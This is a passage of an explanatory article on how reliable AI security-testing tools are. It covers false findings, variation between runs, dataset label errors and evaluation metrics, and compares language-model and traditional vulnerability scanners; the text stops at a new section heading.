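# How reliable are AI security-testing tools? False findings, variation between runs, and validation

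## What do AI security-testing tools report, and how can a report be wrong?

AI security-testing tools use machine learning, now mostly large language models (LLMs), to search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider read, change or disable what the software should protect. The tools produce a list of claims, each identifying a piece of code and a kind of flaw. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide from two foundations that support open-source software, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) write that LLMs now find vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale than any human team, and that this is both a burden and an opportunity for open-source projects. Much of the burden is triage, in which developers work out which claims are true before changing the code, and a tool that is often wrong can take more of their time than it saves.

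### Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and findings

The CVE Program keeps the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each one a CVE identifier. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A condition with no effect on security should therefore not count. An organisation that assigns identifiers needs "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, should lean towards assigning one when it cannot decide, and may withdraw a published record if the vulnerability turns out not to exist. A CVE is therefore good evidence of a real flaw but not quite proof, which matters because many tests of these tools use CVEs as their answer key.

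A weakness is more general. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of weakness types, and its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. A single CWE entry can underlie many CVEs in unrelated products. In SQL injection, for example, a program pastes a user's text into a database command, so the user can rewrite the command. In use-after-free, a program keeps using memory after giving it back.

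A finding is a tool's claim that a particular piece of software contains a particular vulnerability. A useful finding includes the details listed in the CVE Program's *Key Details Phrasing*, a template for describing flaws: the type of flaw or its root cause, the component, the product and version, the kind of attacker, the impact, and the route of attack. An invented example is "SQL injection in the search module of ShopDesk 2.1 allows remote attackers to read customer records via the name field". The template also separates the point where the error occurs from the point where the attacker's input enters. In a large program these can be many files apart, and a tool can get one right and the other wrong.

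### What the tools take in and put out

AI security-testing tools are usually compared with two older techniques, static analysis and fuzzing. Static analysis (SAST) searches source code by fixed rules without running the program. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, describe how such tools trace data from untrusted inputs (sources) to sensitive operations (sinks), typically database queries. People have to write the rules, and the tools don't report flaws that fit none of them. A fuzzer runs the program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes or similar failures. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so a developer can replay it, but the fuzzer tests only the code that its inputs happen to reach.

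The simplest AI tool is a classifier trained on functions that people have already labelled. It takes in one function and labels it vulnerable or safe. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) sets up the task this way. The label doesn't identify the line, the cause or the attacker, so someone still has to do most of the triage.

A general-purpose language model can read the same function, or a few related ones, and give a verdict and an explanation in prose. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 papers, distinguishes this use of a model, with one prompt and one response, from an agent. An agent repeatedly looks at the current state, chooses an action, carries it out and reads the result. The control program, prompts and tools around the model are called its harness.

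Some agents explore a project's code repository, opening files, following calls from one to the next and recording findings as they go. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a framework of this kind that takes an hour or two on a medium-sized project and fills a table in which a check mark means "has vulnerability". Other agents attack a running copy of the software by sending requests, reading the responses and trying to cause the harm itself. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) presents the system of XBOW, a company that sells such testing. Its agent has to submit evidence, which non-AI code then checks. A check that decides whether a test triggered the vulnerability is called an oracle.

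These categories of tool overlap. Li and colleagues include tools in which a language model writes new rules for a conventional static analyser, and others in which it gives the analyser likely sources and sinks. In both cases, a mistake by the model becomes a wrong rule that the analyser applies across the whole project.

### The ways a report can fail

A false positive is a finding that describes no real vulnerability. It is called a hallucinated finding if it rests on code, behaviour or evidence that the model made up or misread. The crudest false positives rest on something that does not exist, such as a function the project never had or a path through the code that no execution can take. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) reports invented paths and false statements about past CVEs in models' explanations of C code. Agents that run commands can also produce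 false positives. Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that made a quoting error in a command, read the password file of its own machine and took it for the target's.

Perhaps more often, a tool reports code that exists but is harmless. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models on ten small JavaScript projects, running each configuration five times on each project. Snyk sells a static scanner, and the benchmark used that scanner's output as its answer key. In one project, a web page inserted a username into a SQL command and passed it to a function named `dbQuery`, which wrote the text to a log and returned an empty list. All 25 model runs on this project reported SQL injection, which was impossible because the code didn't use a database.

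A flaw can also be a real coding mistake that attackers cannot exploit. Suppose a function copies text into a buffer without checking the text's length, but the function's only caller has already cut the text to fit. A careful developer might well fix this weakness, but nobody can exploit it as the program stands. According to an early CWE FAQ (2009), a weakness may become a vulnerability when it is in deployed software where attackers may be able to reach it. It is often impossible to tell from one function whether a weakness is exploitable, because that depends on code elsewhere.

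A finding can also have the right verdict but the wrong location or cause. Hu and colleagues give an example of a C function that evicts an entry from a cache. The function calls a helper, `cache_remove`, and an out-of-date comment beside it describes the helper as removing the entry, but the helper only takes the key out of an index. A few lines later, the function frees the entry's memory and then writes the entry's name to a log, which is a use-after-free. The model correctly reported a use-after-free, but attributed it to the helper and pointed to a harmless line between the helper call and the actual free. A score based only on verdicts would count this as a success, but a developer who followed the explanation would repair the wrong line and leave the bug in place.

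The same study suggests that such cases are common. The researchers asked four models about each function in 64 pairs, where one function had a use-after-free and the other was its patched version. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, while calling every function vulnerable would have been right 50% of the time. They named the correct weakness class for only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. The share of pairs in which a model called both versions vulnerable ranged from a third to more than half. The task was hard because the models saw single functions with little of the surrounding code.

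A missed flaw, or false negative, is the hardest error to notice because it leaves no trace in the report. An empty report looks the same whether the code is clean or the tool stopped early. Tal and colleagues describe models that found one instance of a repeated flaw but didn't list the others. In the largest project, one configuration missed every path-traversal finding in the answer key (path traversal lets an attacker steer a file operation outside its intended folder). No independent reviewer had confirmed that key, so some of these "misses" may be findings that the scanner overstated.

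Finally, a tool's findings can change between identical runs. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran the same prompts on the same web plugins three times, and no model gave fully consistent results, though Google's Gemini came close. GitHub tells users of its framework that a second run can sometimes lead to entirely different results. Even when runs report a similar number of findings, the findings themselves can differ. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans each reported between 125 and 147 findings, but the specific findings kept changing.

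### Counting the errors

To put numbers on any of this, evaluators need ground truth, a list of the vulnerabilities known to be present. They compare the tool's output with it under some scoring rule for what counts as a match, and sort the results into four groups. True positives (TP) are real flaws that the tool reported, and false positives (FP) are reports of flaws that are not there. False negatives (FN) are real flaws that it missed. True negatives (TN) are safe items that it rightly left alone. Four ratios follow:

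- Precision, the share of reported findings that are real: $TP/(TP+FP)$
- False discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are false: $FP/(TP+FP)$, which equals one minus precision
- Recall, the share of the real vulnerabilities that the tool reports: $TP/(TP+FN)$
- False positive rate, the share of safe items that the tool wrongly flags: $FP/(FP+TN)$

The false discovery rate is the share of a tool's reported findings that are false, while the false positive rate is the share of safe items that the tool wrongly flags. The two are easy to confuse, but a tool can have a false positive rate of 2% and a false discovery rate above 90%, as the example below shows. Calculating the false positive rate also requires a count of safe items. This count is simple for a classifier that labels functions one by one, but awkward for an agent that searches a repository and returns a list, because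 there is no set definition of an "item". Li and colleagues, who study whole projects, report false discovery rates.

Many papers combine precision and recall into one figure, F1, their harmonic mean. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) preferred to keep the two separate in *SATE VI Report*, an evaluation of static analysers by the US standards institute NIST, because tools that perform quite differently can have the same F1. That seems the better practice for someone choosing between a tool that misses half the flaws and one that reports them among many false findings.

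### Why rarity swamps precision

A tool with high recall and a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false reports. In a project with 10,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, a tool with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate would flag 18 of the vulnerable functions and about 200 of the 9,980 safe ones. The developer would receive about 218 reports, 18 of them true, so precision would be about 8%.

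In general, if a share $p$ of the functions is vulnerable, recall is $r$ and the false positive rate is $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is tiny, the second term makes up most of the denominator. Perfect recall would raise precision in the example to only about 9%. Reaching 50% would require a false positive rate of about 0.18%, or one false alarm in roughly 550 safe functions. Dolan-Gavitt makes the same point with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

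The density of flaws in this example is made up, and nobody knows the density in a real project, but it is certainly far below the one half used in many test sets. On a set with as many vulnerable functions as safe ones, the example tool would have a precision of about 98%. Delaitre and colleagues warn that their synthetic tests had one clean case for every flawed one, whereas flawed places are much rarer in practice, and that results may differ on production software for this reason among others. A balanced set can make even a useless tool look better than it is. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) points out that flagging every function in such a set gives perfect recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 0.67.

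Accuracy, the share of all items that a tool labels correctly, is misleading when flaws are rare. The tool in the example labels 98% of the functions correctly, but a tool that never reported anything would score 99.8%. Accuracy can mislead even when flaws are less rare. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites CodeBERT, a widely used trained model, as having an accuracy above 60% while missing 70% of the vulnerable functions.

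### Accuracy and stability

When taken from a single scan, these ratios don't show whether the next scan would give the same list. A tool's run-to-run variance is how much its findings change when it scans the same code again with the same settings. This is separate from how often the tool is right.

| | Same answer on every run | Answer changes between runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right when given** | One scan is enough to get it | One scan may miss a real flaw that another would report |
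| **Answer wrong when given** | The error survives any number of repeats | False reports come and go, and each scan brings new ones to check |

Rule-based static analysis belongs in the left-hand column by design, because its output stays the same if the code and rules do, but that alone does not put it in the upper row. Snyk's scanner matched its own answer key perfectly in every run, as it was bound to, but in one project it missed a database command built by pasting in an identifier every time. All 25 model runs flagged that command, and Tal and colleagues accept that the miss is probably a real gap in their product.

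Language models can also give consistent but poor results. On that project, one Claude configuration scored an F1 of 40% against Snyk's key in all five runs. The score measures agreement with a competing product rather than truth, and the key's own gap counted against the model, but a steady score is clearly not evidence of a good one. Repeating a scan exposes only the errors in the right-hand column. A sixth run would very probably have produced the same false report about the log-writing `dbQuery` as the first five, and reading the four-line function was the way to discover that the report was false.

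## Why do trained vulnerability detectors lose their accuracy on real code?

Until large language models took over, most research on AI vulnerability detection used classifiers trained on labelled functions. LineVul, a 2022 detector based on CodeBERT, had an F1 of 91% in its own paper. When Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) ran it over whole projects in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, its F1 was 2%. The drop was largely due to the data and the tests. Models from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use much of the same data to judge newer ones.

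### From a security fix to a label

A classifier needs thousands of labelled functions, but nobody has a list of every flaw in a real program, so researchers infer the labels from past fixes. If a commit (a recorded set of changes to a project's code) fixed a vulnerability, the code it changed was presumably vulnerable before. Big-Vul, a dataset of about 189,000 C and C++ functions, uses commits linked from CVE records. Devign, a dataset of about 27,000 functions, came from a search of commit messages for security-related words, followed by a manual check of the matches.

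In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) tested how accurate the labels are in four datasets. Two of them read 70 random functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset, along with the evidence behind each label. In the three datasets drawn from real projects, 20% (Devign), 46% (Big-Vul) and 71% (D2A) of these labels were wrong. The samples were small, so each figure could be off by about ten percentage points. All the labels they checked were right in the fourth dataset, Juliet, which consists of generated programs with planted flaws.

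The first errors come from the search for commits that fix vulnerabilities. A commit whose message contains the word "memory" may have nothing to do with unsafe memory use. In Big-Vul, many CVE records for the Chromium browser led to the wrong commit. D2A labels a function vulnerable if a static analyser's warning disappears after a supposed fix. More than 97% of those warnings came from the analyser's least reliable class, and most were false.

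Even a commit that does fix a vulnerability can produce wrong labels, because the datasets label every function it changed as vulnerable. Suppose a developer fixes a buffer overflow by adding a size parameter to a function. The developer must then edit every caller to supply the size, so the dataset labels every caller vulnerable too. Developers also tidy up or rename code in the same commit. Such edits caused about 64% of the wrong labels that Croft and colleagues found in Devign and 53% of those in Big-Vul.

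The safe labels are harder to check. In Big-Vul, a function counts as safe if the commit changed its file but not the function itself, so a function with an unnoticed flaw is labelled safe. If someone later fixes the flaw, the same function can appear in the dataset again, labelled vulnerable. Such contradictions are rare in Big-Vul, but 47% of the entries in D2A have an exact copy with the opposite label, mostly because of how its creators processed the analyser's warnings.

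Duplicates are another problem. Datasets often include several versions of a project, so a function that barely changes appears many times. Croft and colleagues report in their abstract that 17–99% of data points are duplicated, though their detailed results give about 10% for Devign, 17% for Big-Vul, 84% for Juliet and 98% for D2A. When researchers split the data at random, copies of one function end up in both the training and test sets, and a model can score well by memorizing the answer. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul on each dataset and removed from the test set every function with a near-copy in the training data. On D2A, recall fell from 63% to 5%. On Big-Vul, the results barely changed, so duplicates can't explain every high score.

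The last source of error is class imbalance. About 46% of the functions in Devign are labelled vulnerable, far more than in any real project. As the first section showed, this makes precision look much better than it would be in use. It also affects what a model learns, and Chakraborty and colleagues' Real-Vul dataset shows how hard that effect is to correct.

### Scanning the whole project

The Real-Vul dataset is designed to test detectors on the kind of task a developer would give them. Chakraborty and colleagues took the ten projects with the most vulnerabilities in Big-Vul, including Chromium and the Linux kernel, and extracted all their functions instead of only those near a fix. They split the data by date, using earlier fixes for training and later ones for testing. The test set has 1,110 functions with a known vulnerability and 913,249 without, so about one function in 820 is known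 to be vulnerable. They label the functions without a known vulnerability "uncertain" because some may contain unreported flaws.

They first reproduced four detectors on the kind of data used in the original papers, then tested them on Real-Vul:

| Detector | Precision, original data | Precision, Real-Vul | F1, original data | F1, Real-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 87% | 1% | 93% | 2% |
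| LineVul | 96% | 1% | 90% | 2% |
| ReVeal | 29% | 10% | 38% | 17% |
| IVDetect | 39% | 2% | 24% | 2% |

Precision fell by up to 95 percentage points and F1 by up to 91. The largest F1 drop, for DeepWukong, compares a model trained and tested on artificial programs with one retrained on Big-Vul, so the two scores are not directly comparable. One of the original figures published for IVDetect also looks wrong, because a precision of 39% and a recall of 63% would give an F1 of about 48%, not 24%. LineVul provides the clearest comparison because only its test data changed.

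The rarity of flaws in Real-Vul explains only part of LineVul's fall. Its scores on Big-Vul imply a false positive rate of roughly 0.2%, which would have cut precision to about a third on Real-Vul. But its 89% accuracy on Real-Vul means that it flagged around 11% of the functions with no known flaw, some fifty times the rate on Big-Vul. Undiscovered vulnerabilities could account for only a tiny part of its 114,629 false alarms. Recall rose from 84% to 90%, possibly because Real-Vul takes its vulnerable functions from Big-Vul, so LineVul had probably seen many of them in training.

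Retraining on realistic data did not solve the problem. When trained on the natural mix of functions, LineVul and DeepWukong classified nearly every function as safe, which gave them 99% accuracy but zero recall. With equal numbers of vulnerable and uncertain functions, LineVul reached 99% recall but only 11% precision. LineVul improved most when dead code, which has no effect on what a program does, was added to the vulnerable training examples so that the model relied less on particular words. This raised precision to 37% but lowered recall to 65%, leaving almost two false reports for every true one.

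### Can anyone judge a function on its own?

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) argue in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that cleaner labels would not be enough, because a single function often doesn't contain the information needed to tell whether it is vulnerable. They surveyed 81 papers on trained detectors from leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024, and 88% had detectors judge each function without its surrounding code. One function in these datasets, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, divides by an argument named `num_splits`. If a caller can pass zero, the program crashes, and this is a real vulnerability with its own CVE. If every caller rules out zero first, the same code is harmless.

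To find out how common this is, two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 each from Devign, Big-Vul and a newer dataset called DiverseVul. Only 47 of the Devign functions, 39 from Big-Vul and 65 from DiverseVul were the source of a real vulnerability. All 151 of these vulnerabilities depended on something outside the function, usually the behaviour of another function or the value of an argument. The researchers also took 90 functions labelled safe and were able to invent surrounding code that would make 82 of them vulnerable. This result is much weaker evidence than the first, because many C functions will fail if a caller passes them a bad pointer.

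Whether a label counts as correct also depends heavily on how a vulnerable function is defined. Risse and colleagues judged 50% of the Devign labels they checked to be wrong and could not decide on another 3%, while Croft and colleagues found 20% wrong. Part of the gap arises because Croft and colleagues could accept a "vulnerable" label on a function that calls vulnerable code, but Risse and colleagues accepted it only for the function where the flaw originates.

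If the functions don't contain the answer, detectors may be getting their high scores from spurious cues, which are features that go with the label in a dataset but have nothing to do with the flaw. The survey *Direction for Detection* (Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) gives the crude example of some artificial test programs that have the word "bad" in their variable names. Risse and colleagues tested for subtler cues by training a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function, with no information about word order or code structure. On Big-Vul, the classifier reached an F1 of 86%, against 96% for the best published detector. On DiverseVul it reached only 11%, against 48%, so that dataset seems harder to exploit in this way.

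On Devign, the word counter had an F1 score of 62% and the best published detector 68%. Accuracy is more informative here, at 63% and 68% respectively, because about 48% of the functions are labelled vulnerable and a tool that flagged every function would get an F1 of about 65%. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not prove that published detectors use the same cues as the word counter, but it shows that a tool can score highly on Big-Vul without understanding vulnerabilities.

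### The reply: missing context also hides ability

If a function can't be judged alone, a model whose answer is marked wrong may still have reasoned well from the code it was given. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this case for general-purpose language models in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. In one of their examples, a repaired function requests more memory through a helper called `erealloc` and uses the result without checking it. OpenAI's GPT-4o reported that a failed request would leave the program with an invalid pointer. That would be true of the standard memory function, but `erealloc` ends the program when a request fails, which is visible only in its definition.

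The researchers collected 2,000 pairs, each with a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and tested 13 models on 400 of them. Both versions in a pair came with the same surrounding code, including type definitions and called functions up to two levels deep. The models also had to identify the right cause. GPT-4o judged their explanations, and a manual check of 99 of its judgements found 91 correct.

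When the models saw only the function and gave a yes-or-no answer, most scored between 50% and 55% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the surrounding code and the researchers' stricter scoring, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 67%. It flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the repaired one in 37% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. The largest models had a precision close to 80%, but recall stayed below 50%, so even the best models missed more than half of the flaws.

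The whole gain can't be credited to context, because the scoring changed at the same time. If a model flagged the repaired version for an unrelated reason, it was told to ignore that issue and look again, up to four times. The prompts also described the type of weakness and marked the relevant lines with a comment, which are hints that nobody can give when the flaw is unknown. The added code covered the functions that the target calls but not those that call the target, so it would not settle the `num_splits` example. Li, Xu and colleagues make a good case that tests without context underestimate language models, but their experiment can't show by how much.

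### Same data, different random seed

A trained detector's answers also depend partly on chance. Training typically starts from random numbers and presents the examples in a random order, and a setting called the seed fixes those choices. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022) trained nine detectors on Devign three times each, changing only the seed and keeping the same split between training and test data.

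On average, the three versions of a detector gave different answers on 35% of the test functions. For ReVeal, the least stable detector, the figure was 50%. Very little of this variation showed in the overall scores. The standard deviation of F1 across seeds averaged 2.9 percentage points over the nine detectors and was 2.7 for ReVeal.

A made-up example with eight functions shows how this can happen:

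| Function | Truth | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vulnerable | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| B | Vulnerable | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| C | Vulnerable | Flagged | Cleared | Flagged |
| D | Vulnerable | Cleared | Flagged | Cleared |
| E | Safe | Flagged | Cleared | Cleared |
| F | Safe | Cleared | Flagged | Flagged |
| G | Safe | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| H | Safe | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
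| **F1** | | **75%** | **75%** | **75%** |

Each version finds three of the four vulnerable functions and raises one false alarm, so precision, recall and F1 are 75% for all three versions. But their results differ on half of the functions (C, D, E and F). A paper that reported only F1 would make the versions look interchangeable, even though only one of them detects the flaw in function D.

In the real experiment, when models trained with different seeds gave different answers for a function, 47% of those answers were wrong, compared with 19% when the answers matched. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning that an answer may be unreliable, though agreement is weaker evidence that it is correct. This variation comes from retraining the model and is separate from any variation when a finished model scans the same code twice.

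### Neural networks that guide fuzzers

Fuzzing avoids the labelling problem because running a program shows which parts of it an input reaches, but published gains from machine learning have been hard to reproduce there too. *NEUZZ* (2018) introduced neural program smoothing, in which a neural network learns to predict which branches of a program an input will trigger. A program jumps abruptly from one branch to another, but the network's output changes smoothly, so its gradient (the direction in which the output changes fastest) can suggest which bytes of the input to alter to reach a chosen branch.

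*Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) compared Neuzz and a successor, PreFuzz, with AFL, a standard fuzzer that makes mostly random changes and keeps the inputs that reach new code. The study ran each fuzzer for 24 hours on each of 23 programs and repeated every run 30 times. AFL reached more code than Neuzz on 20 programs and more than PreFuzz on 18. AFL++, the updated version of AFL, had the best result on ten programs, more than any other fuzzer. The paper's improved version of Neuzz beat the original on most programs but rarely beat AFL++.

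Nicolae and colleagues give several reasons why their results differ from the published ones. The neural network's training data included only branches that some input had already reached, so it could not target new ones. The network also learned little. On the image library libpng, its accuracy was 86% but its average recall was only 27%, and it predicted nearly the same branches for every input. Some earlier comparisons had left out AFL++ or run it inefficiently. The earlier studies also seem to have passed every input through a file, which slows all fuzzers down. Nicolae and colleagues argue that this favoured neural fuzzers, which were already slow and so lost less speed.

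Neuzz's developers rejected these findings in a 2024 comment. They blamed bugs in the new test setup and reported that Neuzz did better than AFL after they fixed those bugs. It is therefore still disputed whether the original gain was real. The consequences of a poor network also differ from those of a poor classifier, because the fuzzer reaches less code and may miss flaws but doesn't invent crashes.

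### Have the data problems gone away?

In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) examined VulRepair, a model that writes repairs for vulnerable functions. Its dataset combines two overlapping collections, Big-Vul and CVEfixes, and about half of the distinct test samples also appeared in the training data. VulRepair's published accuracy, the share of its repairs that exactly matched the developers' own, was 44%. It fell to 9% when they removed the shared samples from the training data, and to 13% when they removed them from the test data instead. They also checked test samples from the ten most dangerous types of weakness and found that 56% had incorrect labels and only 31% were both accurate and complete. The dataset had earlier received a quality badge that requires an independent audit.

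That study concerns repair, but the same practices are common in detection research. Ristea and colleagues reviewed 87 highly cited papers on machine-learning detectors. Devign or a direct derivative appeared in 27 of them, and Big-Vul and ReVeal's dataset in 17 each. Most often, researchers split the data randomly into training and test sets, which can let a model train on later versions of a project and be tested on earlier ones. Reported F1 scores on the three datasets show no clear upward trend over the years, although differences in how researchers prepared the data make the scores hard to compare. Ristea and colleagues explain that flawed datasets last because researchers choose them to compare their results with earlier papers, which gives the next group the same reason. Their survey now covers datasets from as late as 2026, but they collected papers only up to September 2024, so it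 is weaker evidence about what researchers do now.

Better datasets exist. Ristea and colleagues point to PrimeVul (2024), which has cleaner labels and splits its data by date, and to CleanVul (2025) and PairVul (2026), which match each vulnerable function with its repaired version. Li, Xu and colleagues checked 50 of their own pairs by hand and found 98% of the labels correct. But even a well-labelled public test set may have been in a language model's training data. Pairing also hasn't made the task easy, since the models' verdicts on the use-after-free pairs in the first section were close to chance.

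## Why do language models report vulnerabilities that do not exist?

In the `dbQuery` example from Snyk's benchmark, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection that could not happen. The code that Tal and colleagues print is short enough to trace by hand (the comments here are new):

```javascript
const username = req.query.username;   // 1. text from the visitor
const sql = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '"
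          + username + "'";            // 2. the text joins a command
const results = dbQuery(sql);          // 3. the command goes to dbQuery

function dbQuery(sql) {
  console.log("Query:", sql);          // 4. dbQuery writes it to a log
  return [];                           // 5. and returns an empty list
}
```

Joining a visitor's text to a command, as in step 2, is a textbook mistake. But `dbQuery` only performs steps 4 and 5 and never sends the command to a database, so the code has no sink. A visitor who types SQL into the username changes a line in a log and gets back the same empty list as every other visitor. A reviewer could fairly warn that the code would become dangerous if someone connected a real database, but it does not contain an SQL injection now.

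### Code that looks like a known flaw

Language models most likely report vulnerabilities that do not exist because the code resembles code that is vulnerable. A query built from user input and passed to a function called `dbQuery` looks like many real injections, and only the body of the function shows that it isn't one. The models also reported an injection in the `DELETE` command that Snyk's own scanner missed. That command is built the same way, but it goes to a real database.

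A model's vulnerability report can't show what the model relied on. A better test is to change how code looks without changing whether it is safe. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) did this with eight models of the time in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. For example, they gave safe functions alarming names, or added a library function often considered unsafe but used it safely. Changes to names and library functions led to wrong answers in 17% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 26% for Google's PaLM2. These figures include missed flaws as well as false reports, and both models are long out of date. Lookalike code is still a concern, though. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recently built a benchmark of 14,822 samples in which the safe code follows real vulnerability patterns but has a less obvious safeguard that blocks the attack.

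### Eleven tools on 24 live projects

Small test programs can show that a mistake happens, but not how common it is in ordinary software. Li and colleagues compared eleven tools on whole projects:

- Five were specialised detectors built around a language model. RepoAudit and LLMDFA use a model to follow data through the code. IRIS asks a model which functions are sources and sinks, then passes the answers to CodeQL, a conventional analyser. In KNighter, a model writes new rules for another conventional analyser, based on past fixes. INFERROI looks for files and other resources that a Java program opens but never closes.
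- Two were general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6).
- Four were traditional analysers with fixed rules: CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and the Clang Static Analyzer.

The tools first searched for 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. The general agents found the most. Codex found 60% of the C and C++ vulnerabilities and 64% of the Java ones, and Claude Code found 59% and 82% respectively. CodeQL found about 14% in both the C and C++ set and the Java set. The specialised detectors for C and C++ found almost none.

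The researchers then ran the tools on recent versions of 24 active projects or parts of projects, including the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim and the Jenkins build server. Nobody knows how many flaws these contain, so recall can't be calculated. They instead sampled up to 300 warnings per tool and project, 6,442 in all, and calculated the share judged false, which they call the sampled false discovery rate.

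The table gives the rates. All the specialised detectors used GPT-5.4. A dash means the study did not use the tool for that language.

| Tool | Type | C and C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | General agent | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | General agent | 74% | 82% |
| CodeQL | Traditional | 86% | 77% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Traditional | 86% | – |
| SpotBugs | Traditional | – | 86% |
| Semgrep | Traditional | 100% | 93% |
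| IRIS | Specialised | – | 79% |
| RepoAudit | Specialised | 95% | – |
| KNighter | Specialised | 96% | – |
| INFERROI | Specialised | – | 96% |
| LLMDFA | Specialised | – | 100% |

Some of these figures rest on very few warnings. LLMDFA produced only ten, and Codex produced 44, nine of which were false. The study ran each tool that uses a language model only once, so it can't show how much their rates would vary between runs.

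Codex also judged whether the warnings were true, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 94%. For each tool and repository, they checked up to five warnings that Codex had judged true and five it had judged false, which should have covered most of Codex's own 44 warnings. Its low rate of false warnings is therefore probably not just due to Codex approving its own work.

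A better model helped some tools much more than others. When GPT-5.4 replaced the older GPT-4 in IRIS, the number of warnings fell from about 2,800 to 268, and the false discovery rate fell from 98% to 79%. In KNighter, where GPT-5.4 replaced the smaller o3-mini, warnings rose from 48 to 270 and the false discovery rate rose from 81% to 96%.

### The causes of 5,896 false reports

To find out why the false warnings arose, two of the researchers read 355 warnings, which took more than 150 hours, and drew up a list of causes. Codex then assigned one main cause to each of the 5,896 false warnings. A manual check of 425 of these labels found 88% correct. The published totals pool all the tools, but the study's counts for each tool allow a split between those that use a language model and those that don't:

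| Main cause | All tools | Language-model tools | Traditional tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified program point | 3,734 (63%) | 3,008 (75%) | 726 (38%) |
| Truncated context | 861 (15%) | 330 (8%) | 531 (28%) |
| Overlooked key point | 543 (9%) | 362 (9%) | 181 (10%) |
| Other | 758 (13%) | 308 (8%) | 450 (24%) |

Some false reports come from misclassified program points, which are harmless variables or calls that a tool treats as relevant to a vulnerability. For example, `new` is the C++ command that allocates memory. One model treated a variable named `new` as a pointer to newly allocated memory that might be null (pointing to nothing), and reported that using it could crash the program. Similarly, IRIS labelled `Map.put()`, a Java call that stores an entry in a lookup table, as a sink (a point where untrusted data can cause harm), so ordinary storage of user data could trigger a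 warning.

Many such errors come from wrong assumptions about what a function does, as with `dbQuery`. Rule-based tools make these errors too. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings on the media program GPAC, and 4,827 of them were for pointers used without a null check. The GPAC functions that supply those pointers guarantee they are never null.

Tools also miss real flaws when they lack information about which of a project's own functions allocate and free memory. When Li and colleagues supplied this information, Codex's recall on known memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% and CodeQL's from 6% to 56%.

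The 63% figure probably overstates the share of misclassification. The researchers checked for misclassification first and recorded only the first cause that applied, so a misclassified warning that also lacked context counts only as misclassified. IRIS with GPT-4 accounts for 1,640 of the 3,734 cases. Among the other language-model tools, misclassification is still the largest cause, at 64% of false warnings.

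Truncated context means that the tool didn't follow the code far enough across functions or files. For example, Claude Code reported a memory leak in `create_cache`, which can fail and return without freeing memory it has already allocated. The warning was false because the caller, `zs_create_pool`, responds to the failure by running a clean-up function that frees the memory two calls further down. Truncated context caused 19% of Claude Code's false warnings. It was a much more common cause among traditional tools, perhaps because a model can open other files.

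A tool may report a vulnerability that doesn't exist because it overlooks a safeguard in the code it was given, such as a null check or a step that cleans the input. Suppose a download page compares the requested filename with a fixed list and rejects any name not on it. A tool that traces the name from the request to the file operation but ignores the comparison will wrongly report path traversal. Ullah and colleagues found the same problem in 2023 in all eight models they tested, which often flagged code after a patch had removed the vulnerability.

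In 401 of the remaining cases, the tool followed a path that the program can't take. For example, Vim has two functions called `gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar`, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, and any copy of Vim contains at most one of them. A model analyzed two consecutive calls as if the first ran the Haiku version and the second ran the Windows version.

Only four of the false warnings occurred mainly because the model failed to follow the prompt, though the researchers checked for that cause last. A prompt's wording can also cause false reports when the model does follow the prompt.

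### Prompts that presume a flaw

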